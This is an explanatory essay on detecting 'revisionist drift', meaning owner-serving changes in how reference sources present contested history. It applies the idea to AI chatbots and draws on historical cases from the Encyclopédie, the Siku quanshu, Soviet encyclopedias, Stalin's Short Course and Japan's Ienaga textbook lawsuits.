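# Detecting revisionist drift in AI systems used as reference sources

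## What is revisionist drift, and why does it matter for AI systems?

Revisionist drift is a sudden or gradual change in how a reference source describes contested matters, where the change serves the source's owner and no new evidence explains it. A reference source is any work or system that people consult for settled facts, such as an encyclopedia, a textbook or, more recently, a chatbot. Its owner is whoever can change it, which may be a publisher, a state, a company or a controlling group of editors.

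A reader might ask a chatbot who gave the order to fire on striking dockworkers a century ago, and the chatbot might name the provincial governor. If the reader asks again a year later, it might say that troops fired in the confusion and that historians disagree about who was responsible. The reader vaguely remembers a firmer answer but has no older version of the chatbot to consult, as they would with a printed encyclopedia. The reader also cannot tell whether the chatbot changed at all, or whether the first reply was just one of several it might have produced on the same day.

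### Change, direction, and no new evidence

The definition has three parts, and each needs its own kind of proof. To show a change over time, someone must have a baseline, which is an earlier snapshot, dated and kept unchanged, to compare with the current one.

The direction of a change is harder to establish. Suppose the governor's political heirs now run a country where the chatbot's owner needs a licence to operate. The softer answer suits the owner, but one such change proves little, since almost any change to a contested answer will suit somebody. If each change were equally likely to go for or against the owner, ten unrelated changes would all go the owner's way by luck only about once in a thousand times. Even then, the ten might share an innocent cause, such as a new batch of training text from one region. The definition depends only on whom the change serves. It does not require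 proof that anyone gave an order, which outsiders can rarely get.

Whether a changed answer counts as drift also depends on the evidence. If an archive had meanwhile released the garrison's telegrams, and they showed that a local captain gave the order, the new answer would be an ordinary update, even if it pleased the governor's heirs. Real cases are seldom this clear, and judging whether a changed answer is a correction or a distortion requires separate criteria.

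Revisionist drift differs from constant bias, which does not change over time, and from random error, which has no consistent direction. A chatbot that has blamed an event on confusion since its first day may be badly biased, but it has not drifted, and comparing snapshots of its answers would show no change. A critic would need an outside standard, such as the work of historians, to detect the bias. Random errors, such as a wrong year or port, do not consistently favour anyone.

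These can overlap, and drift is harder to detect when it comes with a real improvement. For example, a company might release a new model that is more accurate on thousands of questions but gives slightly softer answers to six. Average accuracy will rise, and nobody will notice the six answers unless they were already monitoring those topics.

### What an AI system consists of

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that runs on a very large file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The developer starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the program is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Whatever the model can reproduce about the dock strike is spread across the weights and mixed with everything else, not stored as an article that someone could open and read. Collation, the word-by-word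 comparison of two copies of a text, is therefore of little use. Comparing two sets of weights this way would show billions of changed numbers but give little indication of which answers had changed.

After that first, general stage, the model is still a poor assistant. In the next stage, called post-training, the developer trains it further on sample answers and on ratings of its replies. This adjusts the same weights and shapes how the model answers, including how firmly it treats disputed questions and when it declines to answer, which is called a refusal.

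After a model's public release, its weights normally stay fixed until the next release, but much of what users see depends on text and software the owner adds around the model. One addition is the system prompt, which contains the owner's standing instructions and can be anywhere from a sentence to many pages long. The service places it before the user's question and usually hides it from the user. Because the model computes its reply from all the text it receives, a new line in the system prompt can change answers within minutes, without any training.

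In retrieval, a system fetches documents when a user asks a question, and the model draws on them to answer. Some archives now offer chatbots that work this way. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, explain that the software searches an index of the archive's documents and passes what it finds to an existing language model, which writes an answer with references. This is meant to keep the answer close to the sources, but it does not always succeed, and the chatbot can reach only what the archive has chosen to digitise. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, also draw on fetched web pages, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) classes them with retrieval systems rather than with chatbots that answer from their weights alone. Retrieval makes drift harder to detect because an answer can change when a web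 page changes or the search ranks a different page first, even if the model stays the same.

Output filters, which come last, are separate programs that check a draft reply and can block it, replace it or cut it off midway. A filter may be another model or a plain list of words.

An owner can change a chatbot's answers by changing any of these parts, without changing its name. The chatbot people use in June may therefore have little in common with the one they used under the same name in January.

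### Why one question gets several answers in a day

At each step the model's output is a list of probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the service usually draws one fragment at random according to those odds. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier options. If two continuations have raw scores of 2 and 1, the chance of drawing the first is

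$$\frac{e^{2/T}}{e^{2/T}+e^{1/T}},$$

which comes to 73% at $T=1$ and 88% at $T=0.5$. Early draws matter a great deal, because every later fragment depends on the ones before it. A reply that opens with the governor's name will tend to go on about the governor.

Random sampling is only one reason an AI system's answers vary. Even with randomness set to zero, rounding differences on busy servers can change which word the system picks when two are nearly tied. Retrieval may fetch different pages at different times. Answers can also depend on the user's wording, language and location, and on earlier conversations that the service has stored. Companies sometimes test two versions of a system on different users at once.

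So a pair of replies is very weak evidence of change. If the chatbot names the governor in 70% of replies and omits the name in 30%, and no one changes it all year, asking it the same question twice will still produce conflicting replies 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). In half of those cases the firmer answer will come first, as it did for the reader in the example. For a system like this, a change over time has to mean a change in proportions, such as the governor's name appearing in 70 out of 100 replies one spring and 20 out of 100 the next.

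### How many people look things up this way

About half of American adults (49%) now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 people that February. The figure was 33% in 2024, though Pew worded the question a little differently then. Searching for information is the most common use, at 42% of all adults, while 13% get news this way. An even larger share, 60%, say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% are not sure whether they do.

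Figures from elsewhere are lower but rising fast. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on surveys of roughly 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Between 2024 and mid-2025, the share who used AI in a given week to get information rose from 11% to 24%, and the share who used it to answer factual questions rose from 6% to 11%. Just over half (54%) had seen an AI-written search answer in the past week. Of the people who see such answers, half say they trust them, and 28% say they rarely or never click through to the links. Many say they check other sources on health or politics, but all these findings are self-reported, and people may describe their habits as more careful than they are.

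News is still a minor use of AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, and this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak. A drifting chatbot would therefore also distort how these readers judge other sources.

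Pew's list of uses, which runs from web search to companionship, has no entry for history. Some institutions do expect questions about it, though. Finn and Khosrowi report that the National Library of Luxembourg's chatbot invites users to ask for a summary of what happened on 1 January 1944. They also point out that disclaimers may not help much, because people who have to ask often don't know enough to notice a mistake. The same lack of knowledge makes it hard to notice when an answer has changed.

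Chatbot use is also concentrated, so a change at one company can reach a large part of the country. In Pew Research Center's survey, 44% of American adults said they use ChatGPT and 24% said they use Google's Gemini, while every other chatbot was below 20%.

Meanwhile Wikipedia, which keeps a public record of its edits, is losing visits. Pew Research Center cites an October 2025 report by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, that human page views were down roughly 8% on the same months of 2024. The Foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries, but that is its own interpretation of the trend. The best causal estimate comes from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), which relies on Google having switched on AI Overviews by default for American users in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. It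 compares visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, in a second sample, in French. English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the measure of referrals behind that result. The 5% figure may also understate the effect, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, Google showed the summaries for only some searches, and the data stop in December 2024, before much of the growth recorded in the surveys. The evidence that chatbots themselves reduce traffic is weaker. The literature review in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes studies of page views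 as only loosely suggesting a fall after ChatGPT's release. Even the raw counts are uncertain, because filters for automated visitors always miss some. An essayist in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper run by Wikipedia's editors, suspects that the human audience is smaller than the charts show.

In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation calls the decline a structural shift. It estimates that about 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia on its own pages each month, while about 5 billion encounter its content somewhere, mostly through search engines. The larger number is a rough guess (90% of everyone online), but if it is close, most people who see a fact from Wikipedia see it on another site, without the edit history. Wikipedia's roughly 273,000 editors also come from its readers, so fewer readers could eventually mean fewer people maintaining one of the main independent records for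 checking a chatbot's answers.

### A printed copy and a hosted service

A publisher can change a printed encyclopedia only by printing it again, and the old copies remain in libraries and homes the publisher does not control. Removing the old text would mean finding every copy. Anyone who keeps one can compare it with the new edition, and because all copies of an edition normally have the same text, a single copy is enough to show what was originally printed.

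The owner of a chatbot usually runs it on machines under its own control and sends users only the replies. There is effectively one central copy, so when the owner replaces it, every user gets the new version at once and loses access to the old one. Some companies let developers use a dated version of a model for a while, but the company decides when to withdraw it. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone may download and keep the weights. However, the download does not include the system prompt, retrieval index or filters that a company adds to the same model in its own app.

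A saved reply is a poor substitute for a printed page. The reader in the example might well find last year's conversation in the account history, if the company still stores it. But that reply was only one of many the system could have given, and it was shaped by the reader's wording and perhaps by location and past chats. Another user who asked on the same day may have received a different answer, so the two can't check their replies against each other as two owners of the same edition could. The system's owner could also change the answer in only one country. Publishers can print regional editions too, but those leave physical copies that people can compare later.

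Unlike a book, a hosted service lets an outsider ask the same question a thousand times for very little money and record how often each answer comes back. These records provide a usable baseline only if someone collects them before the change, on a topic that the change later affects.

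## How were printed encyclopedias altered, and how was it found out?

Readers can use a printed copy to detect a change only if the publisher made the change after selling that copy. The publisher of the *Encyclopédie*, the best-known French reference work of the eighteenth century, altered the text before printing it. Every copy contained the altered text, so readers had no original to compare it with.

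### Le Breton and the *Encyclopédie*

André-François Le Breton, a Paris printer, owned half of the *Encyclopédie* business, and three other booksellers owned a sixth each. They expected to publish five uncontroversial volumes based on an English encyclopedia. But the editors they hired, Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, recruited about 200 contributors and let them write at length, often irreverently, about religion and politics. In 1759, after seven volumes, the Parlement of Paris (a high court) condemned the work and the crown withdrew its licence. The publishers then owed about four thousand subscribers more than 275,000 livres in refunds, according to Kafker and Loveland (2016) in *André-François Le Breton, initiateur et libraire en chef de l'Encyclopédie*.

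Friendly ministers excused them from nearly all of this and let them print the last ten volumes in secret, for release all at once. The books carried a false Neuchâtel address, according to Chartier's *L'éditeur comme censeur* (2011). No royal censor read these volumes, so Le Breton had no official approval to point to if someone took offence. Diderot's daughter said that Le Breton feared the Bastille more than lightning. He also had a lot of money invested in the project, and he began censoring the volumes himself.

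*18th Volume*, Selbst's description for the University of Chicago's online edition, explains the procedure from marks on the surviving pages. Workers set each article in type and printed a proof, a trial copy for checking. Diderot corrected the proof and marked it ready to print. Le Breton went over it only after that, with the help of an associate, Louis-Claude Brullé. They struck out phrases, wrote in milder ones and sometimes removed a whole article. Diderot's friend Friedrich Melchior Grimm later wrote that they also burned the manuscripts as the printing advanced.

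Diderot had considered this kind of risk in his article "Encyclopédie", in one of the early volumes. He advised future editors to send censors printed sheets instead of manuscripts, so that a censor's initials at the foot of a sheet would guarantee that nobody had added or removed anything. The proofs Diderot approved could have worked the same way, but only if someone had compared them with the finished pages, and Le Breton had the proofs.

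Diderot found out in 1764, when he went to consult a long philosophy article under the letter S, probably the one on Arab philosophy, and saw that someone had cut it heavily. He may have suspected something earlier, because he had begged on the proof of another article, "Menace", that nobody touch it. In a furious letter of 12 November, he accused Le Breton of deceiving him for two years. He knew he could restore the text from the proofs, but he refused to ask for them because Le Breton held them and he no longer expected him to act honestly.

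Grimm told the story in his newsletter in 1771 and said that nobody could now measure the damage. He was astonished that he had never heard any of the other mistreated authors complain. Perhaps they never checked their printed articles against a draft. Chartier suggests there may have been few such authors, because nearly all the known cuts were made to articles by Diderot or by Louis de Jaucourt, the most prolific contributor.

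Proof of the changes turned up in 1933, when Douglas Gordon, an American book collector with no particular interest in the French Enlightenment, bought a set of the *Encyclopédie* because the listing mentioned an extra volume. That volume contained 284 pages of marked printer's proofs from 46 articles. German booksellers had acquired it from the Soviet government, but how it reached Russia is unknown. It also holds papers from a subscriber's lawsuit against the publishers, which, according to the University of Chicago's *The "18th" Volume*, have led many to believe that it was Le Breton's own. If so, he had kept the only full record of his changes. Gordon and a colleague, Norman Torrey, published the restored text in 1947.

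The approved proof of the article on sovereignty said that sovereignty exists for the happiness of the people, and that when rulers forget this it "degenerates into tyranny" and stops being a legitimate authority. Le Breton kept the first part and deleted the rest. He also made subtler changes. An article on papal power originally opened by calling the authority that popes had attained a very singular event. In the printed version, the authority that some would like to attribute to the popes "does not seem reasonable to everyone". The change turned a historical fact into a matter of disagreement, as in the dock strike example.

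Other changes were as small as a single word. In "Machiavelisme", Diderot reported Machiavelli's remark that he would rather be in hell with Socrates than in heaven with the dull founders of Christianity. Le Breton removed only "dull". This is sanitization, which means softening or omitting damaging material while keeping the rest accurate. A reader without the page proofs could hardly have noticed the change.

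Scholars still disagree about how much Le Breton's changes mattered. Diderot thought they had ruined the work. Selbst cites the biographer Arthur Wilson's count of about 12,800 words changed, inserted or deleted, but notes that the proofs correspond to just over 3% of the roughly 9,000 pages in the last ten volumes. Many of the doctored articles remain openly critical of the Church. The share of pages is a poor measure of the harm, though, because Le Breton chose his targets and left subjects such as watchmaking alone. He removed an entire article on Christian sects, and from the article on tolerance he removed Jaucourt's section, which equated tolerance with freedom of conscience.

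Le Breton may have altered more than the 46 articles. Selbst argues that the 46 may be all, since the page numbers and column lengths are regular through most of the work and show no other large removals. But small substitutions would not disturb either. In an example of how to use the verb "to vomit", Le Breton replaced insults traded by the Church Fathers with insults traded by "authors", which takes up about the same space. Kafker and Loveland also point to the article "Intendant", which Diderot accused Le Breton of disfiguring and which is missing from the volume of proofs. Gordon and Torrey believed that they had most of the censorship but not all of it, so 12,800 words is best taken as a minimum.

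### The *Siku quanshu*

The Qianlong emperor of China left several altered texts that disagree with one another, whereas Le Breton left one. The emperor's *Siku quanshu*, or Complete Library in Four Treasuries, is a collection of about 3,500 complete books rather than an encyclopedia of articles, but scholars have long used it as a reference source. He began collecting books for it in 1772. His dynasty, the Qing, was Manchu, and the Manchus claimed descent from the Jurchen, who had conquered northern China in the twelfth century. Chinese authors had been calling the Jurchen barbarians ever since.

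In *Forbidden Books*, Schneider (2024) describes how a Qing search of the country for valuable books and manuscripts turned into censorship. About two years into the search, the emperor issued an edict ordering officials to also send in any books they found with defamatory passages. Nearly 3,000 reached Beijing, where examiners decided which to burn in full and which in part. In severe cases, officials destroyed the printing blocks and even stone inscriptions. The Qing burned the books secretly, unlike churches and governments in Europe, which usually burned forbidden books in public.

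The editors also altered books that they accepted for the library. Copyists wrote these books out by hand, often with offensive words replaced. De Weerdt points out in *Isn't the Siku quanshu enough?* that the editors did not mark their changes. Readers complained about the quality of the texts from the start, but most of the changes went unnoticed.

However, many older copies escaped the search. Schneider says that even many of the books on the censors' lists survive, and a Beijing publisher reprinted 634 of them between 2000 and 2005. Scholars can therefore compare the emperor's text with an earlier one. De Weerdt did this for *Waving the Duster*, a notebook from the Song dynasty, which fought the Jurchen. The table shows how many times each term appears in the imperial text and in a modern edition based on a Song printing.

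| Term | Song-based edition | *Siku quanshu* |
|---|---|---|
| 虜, an abusive word for northern enemies | 157 | 2 |
| 狄, "northern barbarians" | 12 | 2 |
| 敵人, "the enemy" | 2 | 49 |
| 金人, "people of Jin" (the Jurchen state) | 30 | 47 |
| 大金, "Great Jin" | 22 | 22 |
| 契丹, "Khitan" (another northern people) | 13 | 14 |

The last two rows matter as much as the first because careless copying would have changed neutral names about as often as abusive ones. Here the neutral names hardly change, while the abusive ones almost disappear.

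Word counts like these do not show how a particular sentence was changed or whether anyone ordered the change. The best evidence for that comes from the *Sanchao beimeng huibian*, a collection of documents on the Song dynasty's dealings with the Jurchen. The censors marked up a working copy with instructions about what to delete or rewrite, and an edition printed between 1908 and 1910 reproduced those instructions as notes alongside the original words, so both survive.

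The emperor had placed copies of the library in seven buildings around the country. Mori (2022), in *文瀾閣本『三朝北盟会編』初探*, checked the instructions against three of these copies, made for Beijing, Rehe to the north and Hangzhou in the south. The instructions were to delete all of the phrases below.

| Original phrase | Rehe copy | Beijing copy | Hangzhou copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "petty little barbarians" | "petty little state" | "petty little state" | deleted |
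| "ate raw flesh and drank blood" | "lived in arms and armour" | "the state grew stronger by the day" | deleted |
| "the ruler of China" | unchanged | "a humane and virtuous ruler" | deleted |

The Beijing copy describes a growing power where the original described savages, and nothing in the sentence would look wrong to a reader. Mori then went through all the surviving chapters of the original Hangzhou copy, which contain about 238 deletion orders. The Hangzhou editors followed 117 of them. The Beijing editors followed 6, reworded the text in 162 cases and ignored 70 orders, while the Rehe editors followed 3, reworded the text in 143 cases and ignored 92. These totals are approximate because some orders were only partly followed.

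Mori's conjectured explanation is that the Hangzhou copy was meant for Chinese readers in the south, who might have been expected to enjoy the insults. For the Rehe copy, he takes his explanation from the historian Qiu Jingjia, which is that the people who rechecked it had not been able to bring all the necessary material with them.

The Hangzhou copy is now a mixture of original and replacement chapters. More than half of that library disappeared during the Taiping civil war of the mid-nineteenth century, and in the 1880s a local collector, Ding Bing, had the missing chapters copied again. Mori shows that for this work the copyists almost certainly used a recently printed edition without the censors' changes. About four fifths of the chapters are now these uncensored replacements, while the remaining originals are more heavily censored than the other two copies. Someone who sampled a few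 chapters could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the whole.

The copies disagree in other works too. In *What is Chinese?*, Van Ess (2021) compares four versions of a Song commentary on the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, a Confucian classic, including one from a separate selection made for the emperor's own use. The commentator had written that China has barbarians just as superior people have inferior ones. In one version the sentence is about "inner" and "outer" instead. In the emperor's version it says that there are good and bad people among the barbarians, which is close to the opposite of the original. The other two leave the passage out. Van Ess concludes that each team of editors had to work out for itself how to produce an acceptable text, and that some were bolder than others. In one case, only the emperor's copy kept a long passage about the need to keep Chinese and barbarians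 apart, with a single term changed.

The emperors may not have wanted all of this. According to *清代對「胡虜夷狄」的文字避忌*, a study of how Qing writers avoided words for barbarians, Qianlong's father complained in 1733 about people who left blanks or altered characters. He thought that avoiding the words so carefully implied that the Manchus were barbarians. In 1777 Qianlong rebuked the library's editors for improperly rewriting such words in two older collections. The study's English abstract says he rebuked them for leaving the words in, but the Chinese version fits better with the earlier edict and the study's theme of self-censorship. If the Chinese version is right, some of the editors altered more than their ruler asked, out of fear of what he might dislike, much as Le Breton acted without a specific order.

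### The *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*

The Soviet state published its main encyclopedia in three editions between 1926 and 1978. Subscribers received the volumes one at a time over many years, and the leaders described in them kept falling from power, a problem Qianlong's editors did not have. The title page of the first volume, in 1926, named a board of fourteen editors, all Old Bolsheviks. Time magazine reported that by 1938, when volume 37 appeared, only the chief editor, Otto Schmidt, was left. The state had shot Nikolai Bukharin and imprisoned Karl Radek, but subscribers already had the volume that listed them as editors.

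The second edition had the same problem with Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's chief of secret police. Volume 5, which went to press in September 1950, contained an admiring article on him and a full-page portrait. The leadership turned on Beria in the summer of 1953, after Stalin's death, and executed him by the end of the year. The publisher then sent subscribers a letter with new pages enclosed.

The details of this episode have changed over many retellings. Brumberg, who edited the US government's journal *Problems of Communism*, placed the article in volume 2 and said that the replacement was about the Bering Strait. Other accounts say it was about the Bering Sea, or an obscure eighteenth-century courtier named Bergholz. The letter itself, which iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial* gives in full in English, settles some of this. It "recommends" removing pages 21 to 24 of volume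 5, and the portrait between pages 22 and 23, with scissors or a razor, leaving a margin for pasting in the new pages. A report in Time from the week after the letter arrived gives the same volume and page numbers.

The letter does not mention Beria, give a reason for the change or say what the new pages contain. Time mentions pictures of the Bering Sea "among other things", and four pages have room for several padded entries, so more than one of the retellings may be right.

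This is the only alteration described here that its publisher announced to ordinary readers. The publisher had little choice, because the old pages were in readers' homes and only the readers could cut them out. Some evidently did not, since copies with the Beria article still exist and collectors seek them out. The announcement also made the alteration famous. Without it, a foreign reader would have needed both an altered and an unaltered copy of volume 5, and a reason to compare them, to discover the change.

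Another Soviet change came to light in roughly the same way. Brumberg found that copies of Volume 9 of the *Small Soviet Encyclopedia*, published in 1941, contain different articles on Franklin Roosevelt. One calls him a "spokesman of the American bourgeoisie", and the other "an outstanding American statesman". Both versions give 28 March 1941 as the date the volume went to press. Brumberg thinks the printers had not finished the run of 90,000 when Germany invaded in June and relations with the United States improved. They discarded the old pages and bound in new ones, on noticeably browner paper. This timing is an inference, but it fits both the paper and the politics. Nothing in the book indicated the change, and the usual assumption that all copies of an edition are identical would have helped to hide it.

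Altering a reference work in a new edition raises less suspicion, because readers expect a new edition to be different. The second edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* came out from 1949 to 1958. Its first volumes appeared under Stalin and its last ones after the Communist Party had denounced his purges in 1956, so the early and late volumes followed different party lines. The official line later changed again. *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (The Christian Science Monitor, November 1982) reported that the newest official encyclopedia had dropped all mention of the mass purges. Western historians at the time estimated that up to a million people were executed in the purges and millions more died in camps. The third edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* was already complete by then, so the report probably refers to the one-volume *Soviet Encyclopedic Dictionary*,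 whose second edition came out that year.

An omission like this could be innocent, because a shorter book has to leave things out. Comparing a thirty-volume work with a single volume would therefore prove little. Comparing the dictionary with its own first edition of 1979 would give stronger evidence, and checking whether the space had gone to something less important would give stronger evidence still. However, it is hard to argue that the omission was a correction, because no new evidence had cast doubt on the purges.

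*When Facts Become Fiction*, published in the Los Angeles Times in November 1991 as the Soviet Union was breaking up, reported that staff of the encyclopedia's publishing house had acknowledged that party ideologues supervised their work for decades. As late as 1989, the ideologues were still pushing for entries that called Lenin the great leader and teacher of the world's workers. By 1991 the pressure had gone, and the editors had to decide, among other things, which of Stalin's associates to label organisers of mass repression and whether to keep describing America as controlled by monopoly capital.

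Andrei Zaitsev, who ran the history department, said that the editors wanted to tell the truth but no longer knew what it was, and that historians did not know either. He sometimes could not find anyone able to write an entry without the old ideology, and contributors now brought in their own political views, from far left to far right. The old editions recorded what the party had wanted people to read in 1926, 1950 or 1970, but not the true figures for the collectivisation of agriculture, which the editors were still trying to establish.

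## How were history textbooks altered, and how was it found out?

Unlike encyclopedia readers, who choose whether to open one and often keep old editions, pupils usually read the history textbook that a ministry, state board or school district has approved. A new edition replaces the old one in every classroom at about the same time, and the next year's pupils never see the earlier text. The Supreme Court of Japan defended state control of textbooks in its *Judgment upon the case concerning constitutionality of screening of textbooks* (1993), reasoning that the content must be accurate and neutral because pupils cannot yet judge what a lesson tells them and have little choice of school or teacher. For the same reasons, pupils are unlikely to notice that a textbook has changed, so someone else has to compare the editions.

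### The Soviet *Short Course*

The central history text of the Stalin years was the *History of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (Bolsheviks): Short Course*, which was compulsory reading from 1938 to 1956. It was credited to an anonymous party commission, and the state printed about 40 million copies in more than a dozen languages. According to Brandenberger and Zelenov in *The Short Course on Party History*, the party leadership ordered all party teaching to follow the book soon after its publication, and libraries had to withdraw competing texts.

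Two party historians, Yemelian Yaroslavsky and Petr Pospelov, had drafted the book during the purges. The police arrested a third author, V. G. Knorin, in June 1937. Stalin kept asking for changes, and after the show trial of March 1938 he had the other two rewrite party history as the story of one vast conspiracy. He received their fourth version as page proofs that April, disliked it, spent the summer rewriting it himself, and published it in September.

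Only a small circle could compare the two texts until after 1991, when the Soviet archives opened, and restrictions limited research for years after that. *Stalin's Master Narrative* (Brandenberger and Zelenov, 2019) dates the breakthrough to 2006–2009, when Brandenberger located many lost outlines, drafts and letters. Four copies of the final proofs had survived in the files of the party's propaganda department. Stalin's personal archive held three of the four versions and part of his own editing. Much of the evidence had survived among the papers of the man who made the changes, as with Le Breton's proofs of the *Encyclopédie*.

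*Stalin's Master Narrative* is a critical edition, a text printed with a record of its variants. It shows Stalin's additions in italics and his deletions struck through. In the interview *Stalin's Catechism* (2019), Brandenberger and Zelenov describe comparing the historians' last draft with the published book, mostly by hand because so many pages had handwriting in the margins. They scanned some drafts and compared them by computer. The edition records only the changes that reached print. The full paper trail runs to several thousand pages, according to Brandenberger and Zelenov's *Stalin's Answer to the National Question* (2014), and some intermediate chapters appear to be lost.

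By the editors' count, Stalin's changes affected about 40% of the book. That figure does not separate a trimmed adjective from a reversed argument, so the editors also sorted the changes into matters of style and matters of content. Brandenberger (2020), in *Stalin as historian*, describes the style edits first. Stalin corrected terminology, removed flowery language, and cut digressions and whole subsections to keep the book to a few themes. The content edits include these:

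- The revolution of 1917 became an almost entirely Russian event directed by the party centre. Stalin cut or played down the part played by workers, soldiers, peasants, women and non-Russian minorities.
- The Comintern, the Moscow-led organisation of foreign communist parties, lost most of its space.
- The draft had warned of an imminent attack on the Soviet Union. The published book described a war among capitalist powers that posed no immediate threat.

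Some of the most effective changes were very small. Before 1917 the Bolsheviks were a faction of a larger Russian socialist party, as were the Mensheviks. In 1909 they broke with the Otzovists, a group that wanted the party to withdraw its deputies from parliament. Parker's *Tall tales of 1912* quotes the draft as saying that the Bolsheviks "drove them out of the Bolshevik faction". In Stalin's version they "expelled them from the Bolshevik organisation". The draft was right, since the Otzovists lost their place in the faction but stayed in the party. The new wording makes the Bolsheviks look as if they were already a separate party. This suited the leadership, which had banned factions in 1921 and did not want readers to learn that the party had once had many.

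Stalin made a larger change to the account of a 1912 party conference in Prague. He replaced two passages of the draft with a claim that the Bolsheviks had to expel the Mensheviks as traitors. Parker checks this claim against documents from the time. At least two Mensheviks attended the conference, and one of them chaired its credentials committee. Later that year, Stalin himself wrote in favour of uniting with Mensheviks who supported the underground party. The draft was also unreliable, because it already contained part of the myth. Comparing the versions shows what Stalin changed, but Parker needed the documents from 1912 to show that the change was false.

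Stalin told his colleagues that the draft had too much detail and too little theory. The draft was long and dull, so his complaint explains many of the cuts, but not why "faction" became "organisation", which saved no space, or why the threat of war became less prominent in the text.

The comparison also showed that Stalin deleted whole pages about his own achievements from the book and gave the credit to Lenin or the party leadership. He cut so much that both historians wrote to him in August 1938 to protest. These deletions contradict Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, who denounced the book in 1956 as Stalin's praise of himself, a claim historians repeated for decades. *Stalin Versus Stalinism*, a sympathetic review of the critical edition, goes too far in concluding that Stalin opposed his own cult. Brandenberger thinks Stalin saw the cult as a useful concession to poorly educated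 readers, and the published book still contained plenty of praise for him. Stalin also ran the party apparatus to which he was transferring the credit.

Schoolchildren used a different book, the *Short History of the USSR* of 1937, which officially had another author. According to Brandenberger's *Stalin's Usable Past*, Stalin edited its proofs too, and the state kept the related papers secret until 1991. In both cases the evidence came out only after the state that owned the textbook had collapsed.

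### Saburo Ienaga and the Japanese ministry

In Japan, an author made the evidence public while the education ministry was still in charge of approving textbooks. The government stopped writing school textbooks after the Second World War. *Developments in 1993*, a Waseda University digest of court decisions, explains that private authors and publishers now produce them and the ministry approves them. Schools may use only approved books.

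The historian Saburo Ienaga wrote a high school textbook called *New Japanese History*. The ministry rejected a version in 1957, and two years later he legally published nearly the same text as an ordinary book. A later printing mentioned the failed screening in its title. Anyone could buy the rejected text, but the book did not show which sentences the ministry had objected to, or why.

Ienaga sued the government three times over 32 years. In the first case, filed in 1965, he won in part in 1974 but lost on appeal and again in the Supreme Court in 1993, according to *Ienaga Textbook Screening*, a summary of the lawsuits. In the second, a Tokyo court ruled in 1970 that the screening amounted to censorship. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 1982, according to the American Historical Association.

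The third case produced the best record. Ministry officials gave their objections orally, and the council that advised the minister met in private. To decide whether the objections were lawful, the judges had to establish what Ienaga had written, what the officials had asked for, what reason they had given and what he finally printed. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning whether or not a Minister of Education's opinions for improvement* (1997) records all of this.

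The ministry could give two kinds of opinion. An "opinion for improvement" was advice, and Ienaga ignored such advice twice in 1980 and still got his book approved. An "opinion for amendment" was a condition the author had to meet, or the ministry would reject the book. The table gives four of these conditions, the first from 1980 and the others from 1983.

| Ienaga's text | The ministry's demand | Its reason | The courts' decision |
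|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese troops killed a great number of Chinese soldiers and citizens immediately after occupying Nanjing | Reword it | It might suggest that the army killed them systematically, on orders | Unlawful |
| Koreans often rose against Japan during the war of 1894–95 | Delete | The events meant were unclear, and only specialists knew of them | Lawful |
| Japanese troops in China sexually assaulted women | Delete these words | Soldiers had done this in many wars | Lawful |
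| An army group called Unit 731 killed thousands of people, mainly Chinese, in experiments | Delete | No reliable research existed yet | Unlawful |

For the passage on Nanjing, an official first suggested writing that the victims were killed when caught up in "the turmoil", but Ienaga refused. He eventually printed that the troops had occupied the city after fierce fighting, "in a state of excitement", and killed a great number of people. The killings stayed in the book, but the phrase about excitement made them sound like a loss of control. The Tokyo High Court ruled the demand to revise the passage unlawful because it had led Ienaga to add that phrase.

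The ministry's reason for the Unit 731 deletion was the easiest to test because it concerned the state of research in 1983. The judges found that 36 books and other materials on the unit had already appeared, including a 1981 academic study and a 1968 work by Ienaga. Journalists and novelists had written many of them, and the full story was not yet known. But no scholar denied that the unit had existed and had killed people in experiments, and 38 years had passed since the war. The court ruled three to two that the minister had acted illegally, according to the American Historical Association (1997).

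The Supreme Court awarded 400,000 yen in damages to Ienaga, who was then 83, but upheld the screening system, as The Japan Times' *Supreme Court backs Ienaga in textbook suit* (1997) reported. He also had to pay three quarters of the legal costs. Another author, Nobuyoshi Takashima, had also sued, over changes to a textbook that urged more attention to the feelings of Japan's neighbours. He won in a district court in 1998 but eventually lost in the Supreme Court, according to History News Network's *Nobuyoshi Takashima*.

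The four reasons in the table differ, but all four demands reduced what pupils would read about Japanese wrongdoing or resistance to Japan. This pattern is weaker evidence of a political motive than it looks, because Ienaga chose which demands to challenge in court. In 1983 he proposed 84 revisions, and the ministry accepted 60 of them without conditions. Its opinions on the other 24 raised about 70 points, and the ones he contested are not a fair sample. The ministry also let him add, in the sentence about sexual assault, that Japanese troops had killed villagers and burnt their homes. The inconsistency of the ministry's reasons is better evidence of a political motive. An official accepted that the assaults had happened but objected that they were too common in war to mention, yet the ministry did not apply this reasoning to the killing and burning.

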